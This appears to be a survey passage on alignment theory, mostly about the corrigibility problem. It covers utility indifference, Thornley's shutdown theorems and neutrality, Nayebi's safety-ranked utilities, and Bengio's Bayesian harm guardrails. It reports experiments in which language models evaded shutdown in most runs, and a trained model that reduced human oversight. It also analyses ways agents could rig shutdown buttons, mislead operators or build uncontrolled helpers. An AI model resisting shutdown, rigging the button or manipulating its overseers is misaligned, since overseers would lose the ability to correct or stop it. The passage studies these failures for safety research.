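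Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben share a machine that can build only one of their two projects, and each values their own project at 1 and the other's at 0. Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. If the machine tosses a coin, each expects 0.5. If it builds Ann's project if it rains and Ben's if it doesn't, each expects 0.9. No fixed weighted sum would require this policy, because the machine has to give more weight to whoever predicted the weather correctly. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves a general version of this result and calculates how these weights should shift as evidence comes in.

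Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually fit one reward model to many people's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical user", which may be a poor guide to average utility. Suppose three of five users prefer answer A by 2 units and the other two prefer answer B by 10. B is better by 2.8 units on average, but with β at 1, the five users together choose A in about 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) surveys many such results, including conditions under which common training methods provably violate basic standards of fair aggregation.

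### Impossibility theorems

Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a ranking for society while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem, because it forbids comparing the strength of different people's preferences. He is more worried about theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which concern populations of different sizes. One of them can be put as a series of steps, starting with a small population of very happy people:

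1. Make these people slightly happier, and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. Give everyone the same welfare, slightly above that of the people added. If there are enough of them, this seems at least as good as the unequal population.
3. Make everyone slightly happier. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original population. Everyone's life is still barely worth living, and the small, very happy population seems at least as good.

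These judgements form a cycle, so any ranking, including one that a machine learns from people, must violate at least one of the four. Eckersley suggests that the machine should be uncertain about the ranking instead, and proves a lower bound on that uncertainty. Since every ranking violates at least one judgement, the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, so at least one of the four has a 25% or greater probability of being violated. For a cycle of n judgements, the bound is 1/n. Eckersley would have the machine ask for supervision unless one action is clearly more likely than any other to be best. Some philosophers would reject one of the judgements instead, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a controversial choice into a machine.

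### Are preferences the right target?

The discussion so far has assumed that people have preferences for a machine to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes that one exists. Someone torn between a career and a family might have no rate at which they would trade one for the other. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. A system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences could therefore do well by changing what people want.

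In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, negotiated by the people affected, instead of trying to satisfy human preferences. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, and would refuse to harm others on request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something similar, since people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are rather than say what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a place for reward functions in narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort.

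This avoids having to find one utility function for a person's whole life, but a machine would still have to infer from human judgements what counts as good assistance, and those judgements can be biased too. A phrase such as "respects the person's autonomy" is also much harder to use in a theorem than a utility function.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their theorem makes the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Since behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake, called *normative assumptions*. A designer could give the machine some of these, for example that what people say they want after calm reflection is better evidence of their values than what they do when tired. This assumption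 would correct the machine's mistake about the late-night viewer, but the designer would have to defend it on moral or psychological grounds, because the behaviour can't confirm it.

Richer evidence can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each reveals something that the other doesn't. Most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest watching people in several. If the machine saw the courier choose routes with different chances of crowding, it could tell the three reward functions apart. Richer evidence doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, even if it includes what people say, because speech is behaviour too. An anti-rational person who wanted more episodes would say that they wanted sleep, so the machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

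When several reward functions still fit, the machine can look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose it can switch off the television at 11 p.m., remind the viewer of the time or do nothing:

| Action | Utility if the person wants sleep | Utility if the person wants the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the television | 1 | −1 |
| Remind the viewer | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

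The reminder limits the largest possible regret to 0.4, compared with 1 for switching off the television or doing nothing. A stricter rule, which picks the action with the best worst case, would have the machine do nothing. Neither rule is much use until the designer has made some normative assumptions, because if R and −R both remain possible, any action that helps under one does harm under the other.

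The machine could also give the person time to think. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, an agent unsure of its own values can expect to gain by refining them before it acts. The late-night viewer, for example, might decide in the morning whether the machine should switch off the television at night.

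## Can preferences be designed so that an agent accepts shutdown?

An agent that defers to people because it is unsure of their values may stop deferring once it becomes confident. The alternative is to give the agent preferences that make it accept shutdown even if its other goals are wrong. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong described this problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent that tolerates correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures and preserves people's control as it changes. For an agent with a shutdown button, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their requirements as follows:

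1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer nearly always violates the second or third requirement. Suppose that at step 1 an agent can leave the button alone, block it or provoke a press. The chance of a press is then 50%, 10% or 90%. At step 2 the agent either shuts down or does a job worth 10. Its expected utility depends on how much it values being shut down:

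| Utility of shutdown | Leave the button | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 | 11 | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Unless shutdown is worth exactly as much to the agent as its job, the agent has a reason to interfere. If a designer fixes the value of shutdown at 10, an agent with a job worth 10.5 has a reason to prevent shutdown.

### Compensating the agent

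Armstrong proposed adjusting the value of shutdown automatically, an idea known as *utility indifference*. The agent has a normal utility function N and a shutdown utility function S, which rewards it for shutting down. After a press it receives S plus a compensation payment, which depends on its earlier action a:

payment(a) = E[N | a, no press] − E[S | a, press]

A press and no press then have the same expected value, so the chance of a press drops out, and the agent picks the action with the highest

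E[N | a, no press]

This removes the incentives in the table but creates other problems. The agent has no reason to keep the button working, so it won't repair a broken one if doing so would interfere at all with its other goals. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it may start a job that is dangerous to leave half finished.

The formula can even reward the agent for causing a button press. Suppose the agent's job is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, and it will find out which before anyone can press the button. If presses are unrelated to the job's value, its expected utility is 6. If it rigs the button to go off whenever the job is worth 2, then no press means the job is worth 10, and its expected utility rises to 10. The agent would give up almost 4 units of utility to rig the button, which violates the third requirement.

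### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) showed that the difficulty extends well beyond expected-utility maximizers. Roughly, an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the button pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have one of these preferences, and a patient agent will make sacrifices to act on it.

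The precise versions concern *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and lotteries over them. A trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. Besides transitivity and completeness, which an earlier section defined, the theorems use these conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and evaluates its current actions accordingly.
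- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between two prospects makes no difference to an agent that is indifferent between them.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
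- **Pareto Indifference.** The agent is indifferent between trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

The First Theorem assumes transitivity and the first five conditions in the list. It applies when the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and when its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent then reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

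The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness. Together, these imply that if an agent has no preference between X and Y, anything it likes more than X it also likes more than Y, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, each short or long trajectory contains between 0 and 5 of them, and the agent prefers more facts when trajectories are the same length. If it has no preference between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a short one with four facts to that long one. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. In the other 30, it has a reason to influence when it gets shut down.

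The Third Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, completeness and transitivity. It also assumes some patience. In the simplest case, the agent would give up e units of utility now for ke more at the next step, and would refuse e more now if it cost le at the next step. Then at least one of these preferences holds:

- (i − e, j + ke) over (i, shutdown)
- (i, shutdown) over (i + e, j − le)

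Here i and j are the utilities at the two steps before any trade. An agent with the first preference would sacrifice utility to prevent a shutdown, and an agent with the second would sacrifice utility to cause one. By completeness, the agent must prefer one of (i, j) and (i, shutdown) or be indifferent between them. Transitivity and the agent's willingness to trade then imply that it has one of the two preferences.

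In Thornley's example, the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between being shut down after the first step and running for a second step in which it discovers nothing, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown, and more patient agents would give up more.

A safe agent must violate at least one of the conditions. The obvious choice is to violate indifference to tampering by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy button, mislead the operator or make threats. Its aversion could also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence instead, because the compensating utility for shutdown depends on what else the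 agent could have done.

### What a request to shut down means

Thorstad thinks these theorems give little reason to fear that AI systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather keep a disgusting object in its mouth, but drops it when asked. The First Theorem doesn't include such a request. As in the off-switch game, a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be a mistake, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to dislike ignoring it.

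This is a good objection to inferring a catastrophe from the theorems alone. But the agent will treat the shutdown request this way only if it cares somewhat about people and takes the request as good evidence. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training has given the agent the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

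Experiments on language models don't settle the question. In a study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models in the study resisted more when this instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over the user's instructions. But Google DeepMind researchers found that three models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to shut themselves down.

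### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness so that the agent has *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in trajectories of equal length, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory.

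Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. A competent agent still wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because it is never certain how long it will run. Whether or not it resists, it gives some probability to every possible length of run, so both options are mixtures of the same lengths.

Thornley compares this to a wheel that picks a flavour of ice cream for you. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. The same principle applied to trajectories yields *Neutrality*, which means the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one trajectory length to another.

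Suppose a badly trained agent cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists the shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it is better for each length of time the agent might run. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists under two conditions. The agent must never pick an option it likes less than another available one, and for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown must be at least as good for every length and better for at least one. He argues that the second condition almost always holds, because resisting takes resources the agent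 could use for its goals.

Neutrality doesn't say what to do when one option is better for a short life and the other for a long one. With some further conditions, Thornley derives *Neutrality+*, which tells the agent to maximize

Σₗ uₗ(X)

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of option X given that the trajectory has length l, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. An agent with this rule behaves as if it can't affect when it will be shut down, but it can still invest. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

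The rule has a weakness similar to that of utility indifference, because good news about a long life can count in favor of an action. In another of Thornley's examples, surviving after resisting would show the paperclip agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. If a paperclip counts equally in a short life and a long one, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists.

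Thornley replies that surviving after barely trying would be even better evidence of power. If the agent would expect 11 paperclips after surviving that way, it prefers a token effort that raises its chance of surviving only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects that evidence of people's willingness to let the agent continue will matter more than evidence of its power. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on the agent having beliefs that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

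### Training small agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce these preferences. Their agents collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. An agent ran through the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier runs. On run i, collecting a coin of value c earned

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

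Here n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could have collected given that length. For most of the agents, λ was 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in seven of its first ten runs. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻² = 1.23. Since the agent can't remember its choices, it does best by choosing each length half the time. Thornley and several colleagues had earlier proved that any policy that maximizes this reward is perfectly neutral and perfectly useful, in the senses defined below.

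The researchers trained agents with PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, and tested them on 200 unfamiliar grids. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the task and tested it on 1,000 others. Neutrality measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the two lengths. Usefulness is the share of available coin value the agent collects, given the length it chose.

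| System | Usual reward: usefulness | Usual reward: neutrality | New reward: usefulness | New reward: neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The grid agents became more useful with the new reward, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorizing the training grids. These results show that training can make small agents choose lengths at random in unfamiliar cases.

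These results are much weaker evidence about shutdown. In 100 further scenarios, the language model could earn more by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 91% of the time with the usual reward and 47% with the new one. The 47% rate is roughly what one would expect from a model that treats the decision as a choice between two lengths and picks either with equal probability. Thornley's argument requires an agent that recognizes both options as mixtures of lengths and never gives anything up to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested for this.

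The usefulness score also doesn't count the value lost by choosing a short run. The language model scored a perfect 1.000 even though it took the less valuable coin in 564 of 1,000 cases, because that coin was the best it could get in a short run. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long route can make this loss arbitrarily large. Thornley expects Neutrality+ to limit the loss in realistic settings, where agents can't simply choose how long they will run.

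### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi keeps complete preferences but divides the agent's utility into five terms, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0:

1. Deference is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
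4. Low impact is a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Task utility lies between −B and B.

The single-step theorem applies to the partially observable off-switch game from an earlier section, with messages added. It requires these three margins to be positive:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

where c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. Every optimal policy then waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. Within those limits, it maximizes task utility.

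Suppose B is 1, c is 1/2 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting always scores higher. Unlike in the original off-switch game, this holds however often the person makes mistakes, because the designer rewards waiting directly.

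A corrigible agent can still do harm if the person overseeing it is careless. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent behaves as it should and acts, so the person ends up with −2 instead of −1.

A trained agent would have only estimates of the five terms and might not plan perfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in its estimated total utility, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one. Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or having avoidable impact is at most

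(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

With the weights above, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05, or 16%.

Over T rounds with discount factor γ, the bound on the probability of any failure becomes

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × Σⱼ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here the errors in estimated utility are per round, and ε₀ = 2γR/(1 − γ), where R = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the maximum utility of one round. Each margin must exceed ε₀ because one misstep could bring gains in every later round.

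Meeting that requirement takes a very low γ. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist if γ is below a limit of at most 1/3, and suggests capping rewards otherwise. In fact, γ must be below 1/9 for Δ₃ to exceed ε₀, because Δ₃ is less than α₄ and R is more than four times α₄. An agent with such a low γ values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Even with γ at 1/10, the last factor in the bound is 11,111 after five rounds, so tiny errors make the guarantee meaningless.

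The multi-step theorem also guarantees that people will benefit on balance, but only if the agent's expected task utility is at least B in every round without a failure. Since B is also the maximum, every such round would have to be perfect, and the permitted error would then be zero. The single-step version is more useful. It guarantees a nonnegative expected benefit if the agent is optimal, the person always stops actions that look worse than shutdown, and shutdown does no harm on average.

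Nayebi also considers agents that attackers have modified. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, we could build an agent that follows the rules while running it and breaks one if the program finishes. A perfect safety checker could then be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do in every case. Proofs about particular agents or restricted designs are still possible.

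The exception is when an inspector checks only a fixed number of the agent's steps. The inspector can then run the agent repeatedly in simulation, and Nayebi proves that this takes a manageable amount of time and can keep the agent's details private. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one that never misbehaves within those steps, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated probability of misbehaving is below 1/4. The test would therefore usually pass an agent that misbehaves in one run in ten.

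### When no reward is large enough

Nayebi's finite weights work because the task can never be worth more than B. If obeying a shutdown command is worth 100 and the task may be worth 1,000, the agent will disobey. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue for *non-Archimedean* preferences, in which no amount of a lower good outweighs a higher one. Such preferences violate continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The agent gives each option two utilities, one for following the shutdown instruction and one for the task, and compares the task utilities only when the shutdown utilities are equal.

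The preference about shutdown also has to depend on the instruction. If the agent always valued staying on or always valued shutting down, it would have the same incentives as the agent in the two-step example. Here the agent values shutting down if the person says "shut down" and staying on if the person says "don't".

Benavoli and colleagues also give up completeness, but in their model of the person's preferences. Thornley gives it up in the agent's own.

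Strict priority lets a tiny gain in a higher-priority utility outweigh any gain in a lower one, like refusing to cross a street for $10 because of the small risk of death. An agent that maximizes the expected value of each utility in order of priority might spend all its time checking its microphone for shutdown commands, just to make obeying them slightly more likely. A designer could tell it to ignore very small differences, but would then have to choose a threshold, which brings back the finite trade-offs that strict priority was meant to remove.

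### Successors, persuasion and training

An agent that accepts shutdown might still build one that doesn't. An agent with utility indifference has no reason to put an off switch on its helpers, since it cares only about what happens if nobody presses its own button. Thornley argues that a neutral agent would usually copy itself, which produces more neutral agents. To make a different kind of helper, it would have to run a training process, which people could more easily notice. This seems right for helpers that the agent builds, but it could also hire an existing AI system that nobody trained to be neutral. Nayebi's multi-step theorem assumes that every new agent inherits the five terms. The strict-priority agent would need an instruction that explicitly covers its helpers.

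Manipulating the operator is harder to rule out. A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to mislead people, but it can sometimes mislead them without sacrificing anything. If it has to write a progress report anyway, an overly optimistic report may take no more effort than an accurate one, in which case Neutrality doesn't forbid it. The agent may also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the button. Thornley would provide several separate ways to shut the agent down. He would also train it to dislike resisting, since even a weak aversion means it would have to give something up to resist.

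Nayebi's truthfulness term rules out lies but not selective truths. In the proof, the agent predicts how the person will respond to each true message and picks the message that leads to the highest expected task utility. It could describe a plan's benefits and leave out its risks, unless the impact penalty discourages this. If the strict-priority agent gets equal credit for obeying either instruction but can carry out "shut down" more easily, it gains by persuading the operator to give that instruction.

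These preferences would also have to survive training. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than human values or a general aversion to tampering, because the rule is simple and trainers can observe a trajectory's length exactly. Nobody has tested this comparison. Benavoli and colleagues say that a preference that changes with the instruction is hard to learn from examples of people's choices. A neural network that produces a single finite score can't represent strict priority, so designers would have to build the ranking into the way the agent chooses.

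Nayebi suggests ways to measure each term in a language model, such as measuring truthfulness by checking the model's statements against retrieved documents. The abstract refers to the mean-squared error of these estimates, but the proofs require the error to be small after every possible history. A network can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare situations, and an agent that searches for high scores is likely to find those situations.

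## Can the risk of an action be bounded when the true model of the world is unknown?

A developer who is unsure of an agent's goals can still check each action before the agent takes it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues for doing this while the system is running. Tests before release cover only some situations, and a system may recognize them and behave well only while being tested. A guardrail has the narrower job of judging one proposed action. But the probability of harm depends on how the world works, and we don't know which of the guardrail's world models is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the 2024 paper from the first section, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on this probability that holds without knowing which model is true.

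### A committee of experts

The argument starts with an imaginary committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world ("theory" here means a world model), and all the theories fit the evidence equally well. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which.

Suppose nine members estimate the risk of an action at 0.1% and the tenth estimates it at 40%. The average is about 4%, which understates the risk by a factor of almost ten if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't understate the risk, whichever member is right.

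A long enough list of theories will include one that predicts disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest risk estimate among only the theories that are still plausible. This is safe only if the evidence is unlikely to make the true theory look implausible.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

Evidence can mislead, since even a fair coin sometimes lands heads ten times in a row. To limit how badly it can mislead, the proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior. Let p be that posterior now. For each possible next observation z, let q(z) be its probability under the true theory, and let m(z) be its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies p by q(z)/m(z), so the inverse changes from 1/p to

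(1/p) × m(z)/q(z)

The true theory generates the observations, so z occurs with probability q(z). When we average over all the observations that the true theory allows, q(z) cancels:

Σ q(z) × (1/p) × m(z)/q(z) = (1/p) × Σ m(z) ≤ 1/p

The last step holds because the probabilities m(z) can't add up to more than 1. The inverse posterior therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

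Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it lands heads 80% of the time, and each theory starts with probability 0.5. The inverse posterior of the true theory is then 2. Heads lowers the posterior to 5/13 and raises the inverse to 2.6, while tails raises the posterior to 5/7 and lowers the inverse to 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average inverse after one flip is still 2.

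Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse posterior to a share price that never rises on average. If the price multiplied by 20 more than one time in 20, someone who bought the share and sold it at that point would make money on average, which is impossible with such a share. In general, the chance that the price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. Applied to the inverse posterior, it proves the result stated in the first section, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The result holds even if the observations depend on one another or on the agent's earlier actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) contains an earlier version, in which the unknown truth is the policy of a demonstrator whom the agent imitates.

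No general argument could give a much higher floor. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 10% and gives a red light a 5% chance of appearing first, while its only rival makes the red light certain. The red light appears one time in 20, and the true theory's probability then falls to about 0.55%, just above the 0.5% floor for δ = 0.05. Later evidence cannot raise it, because the two theories make the same predictions after the first observation.

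### The ceiling on harm

To decide which theories count as plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning its own posterior plus those of all the theories ranked above it. The running total never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α stays in the set. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the truth therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is in the set, the true chance of harm can't exceed the highest chance that any theory in the set predicts:

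P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), over the theories in the set

Here is an example with four theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60/0.60 = 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08/0.98 = 0.082 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02/1.00 = 0.02 | 0 |

With α at 0.1, only A and B count and the ceiling is 0.02. With α at 0.04, C also counts and the ceiling rises to 0.5. The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.052. A guardrail with a high α can therefore be less cautious than one that uses this average, because it excludes C.

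The confidence we can place in either ceiling depends on the true theory's prior. If each theory started with a prior of 0.25, the theorem gives at most 60% confidence with α at 0.1 and at most 84% with α at 0.04. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. An α that small also admits D, which leaves the ceiling at 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need a plausible set. It multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted chance of harm, takes the largest product, and divides by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example this gives 0.04/0.0125 = 3.2, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

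### If the data are independent

The guardrail could omit α if each observation were an independent draw from one fixed distribution, like repeated tosses of the same coin. In that case, if no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, so that theory eventually becomes the most probable and remains so.

From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and use its predicted harm as the ceiling. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, but its posterior is no larger, so its predicted harm must be at least as high. In the example, the chosen theory is C, so the ceiling is 0.5.

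With this version, the designer doesn't need to know the true theory's prior, but also can't tell when the ceiling becomes reliable. The ceiling can take a long time to become reliable if the theories are similar. If the truth is a fair coin and the rival theory is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, improving the odds for the truth by a factor of 100 typically takes about 225 tosses. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues consider the independence assumption unrealistic and prefer the result that doesn't need it.

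### The cost of a small prior

Without independent data, the designer must guess the true theory's prior to choose α, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too high. For the 20-bit theory in the first section, α must be below about one in 21 million.

With an α that small, almost any action looks dangerous. For example, we could extend an ordinary theory of how a house works with a clause by which the house burns down if the agent switches on a certain lamp. If nobody has switched on the lamp yet, the new theory fits the evidence just as well, so its posterior is lower only because the clause lowers its prior. A 15-bit clause lowers the posterior by a factor of about 33,000, far too little to remove the theory from the set. Even if the ordinary theory has nearly all the posterior weight, the clause would need about 25 bits, or roughly three characters of text, to remove the new theory.

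A similar theory exists for almost every untried action. More evidence about the rest of the house doesn't help, because the two theories make different predictions only about the lamp, which the guardrail prevents the agent from touching. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method that does not require guessing the true theory's prior. It uses the same supermartingale but keeps each theory until its posterior falls below δ times its own prior. In one of the paper's examples, an urn contains 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and after 61 draws the method showed with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green. A badly chosen prior makes the set of remaining theories larger, but the guarantee still holds.

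For a guardrail, though, this method makes overcaution worse. The lamp theory and the ordinary theory fit the evidence equally well, so their posteriors have changed by the same factor. The method therefore keeps the lamp theory whenever it keeps the ordinary one, however contrived the lamp theory's extra clause is. Bengio and colleagues' set can at least drop the lamp theory if that clause is long enough.

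To reduce overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. A mentor who switched on the lamp would immediately refute the lamp theory. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty makes optimizing risky.

### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" like those of a slot machine. There were ten arms, and the agent could see which of ten features each arm had. Each reward was the arm's average reward plus random noise. Each feature either added 1 to the average reward of every arm that had it or added nothing, and the agent didn't know which features added to the reward. This gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories about the features, all equally likely at the start.

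If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which counted as a death. The most rewarding arms were therefore also the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. The agent favored arms with higher expected reward and updated its beliefs after each payment. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of explosion was above a limit C. The results are from 10,000 episodes:

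| Guardrail | Estimate used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True theory's prediction | Almost no deaths if C was low enough, many if C was 0.1 |
| Averaging | Posterior average | No deaths if C was low, frequent deaths if it was higher; usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Independent-data rule | Prediction of the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low α |
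| Plausible set | Highest prediction in the set | With α near 0, few deaths but little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths |

With intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the more elaborate rule had no clear practical advantage in this test.

The theorem is also little help in choosing α here. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. With α that small, the set at the first step contains all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature yields reward. That theory gives each arm its highest possible chance of exploding, so the guardrail may block every arm before the agent has learned anything. With α at 0.1, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the set at the first step contains only ten theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

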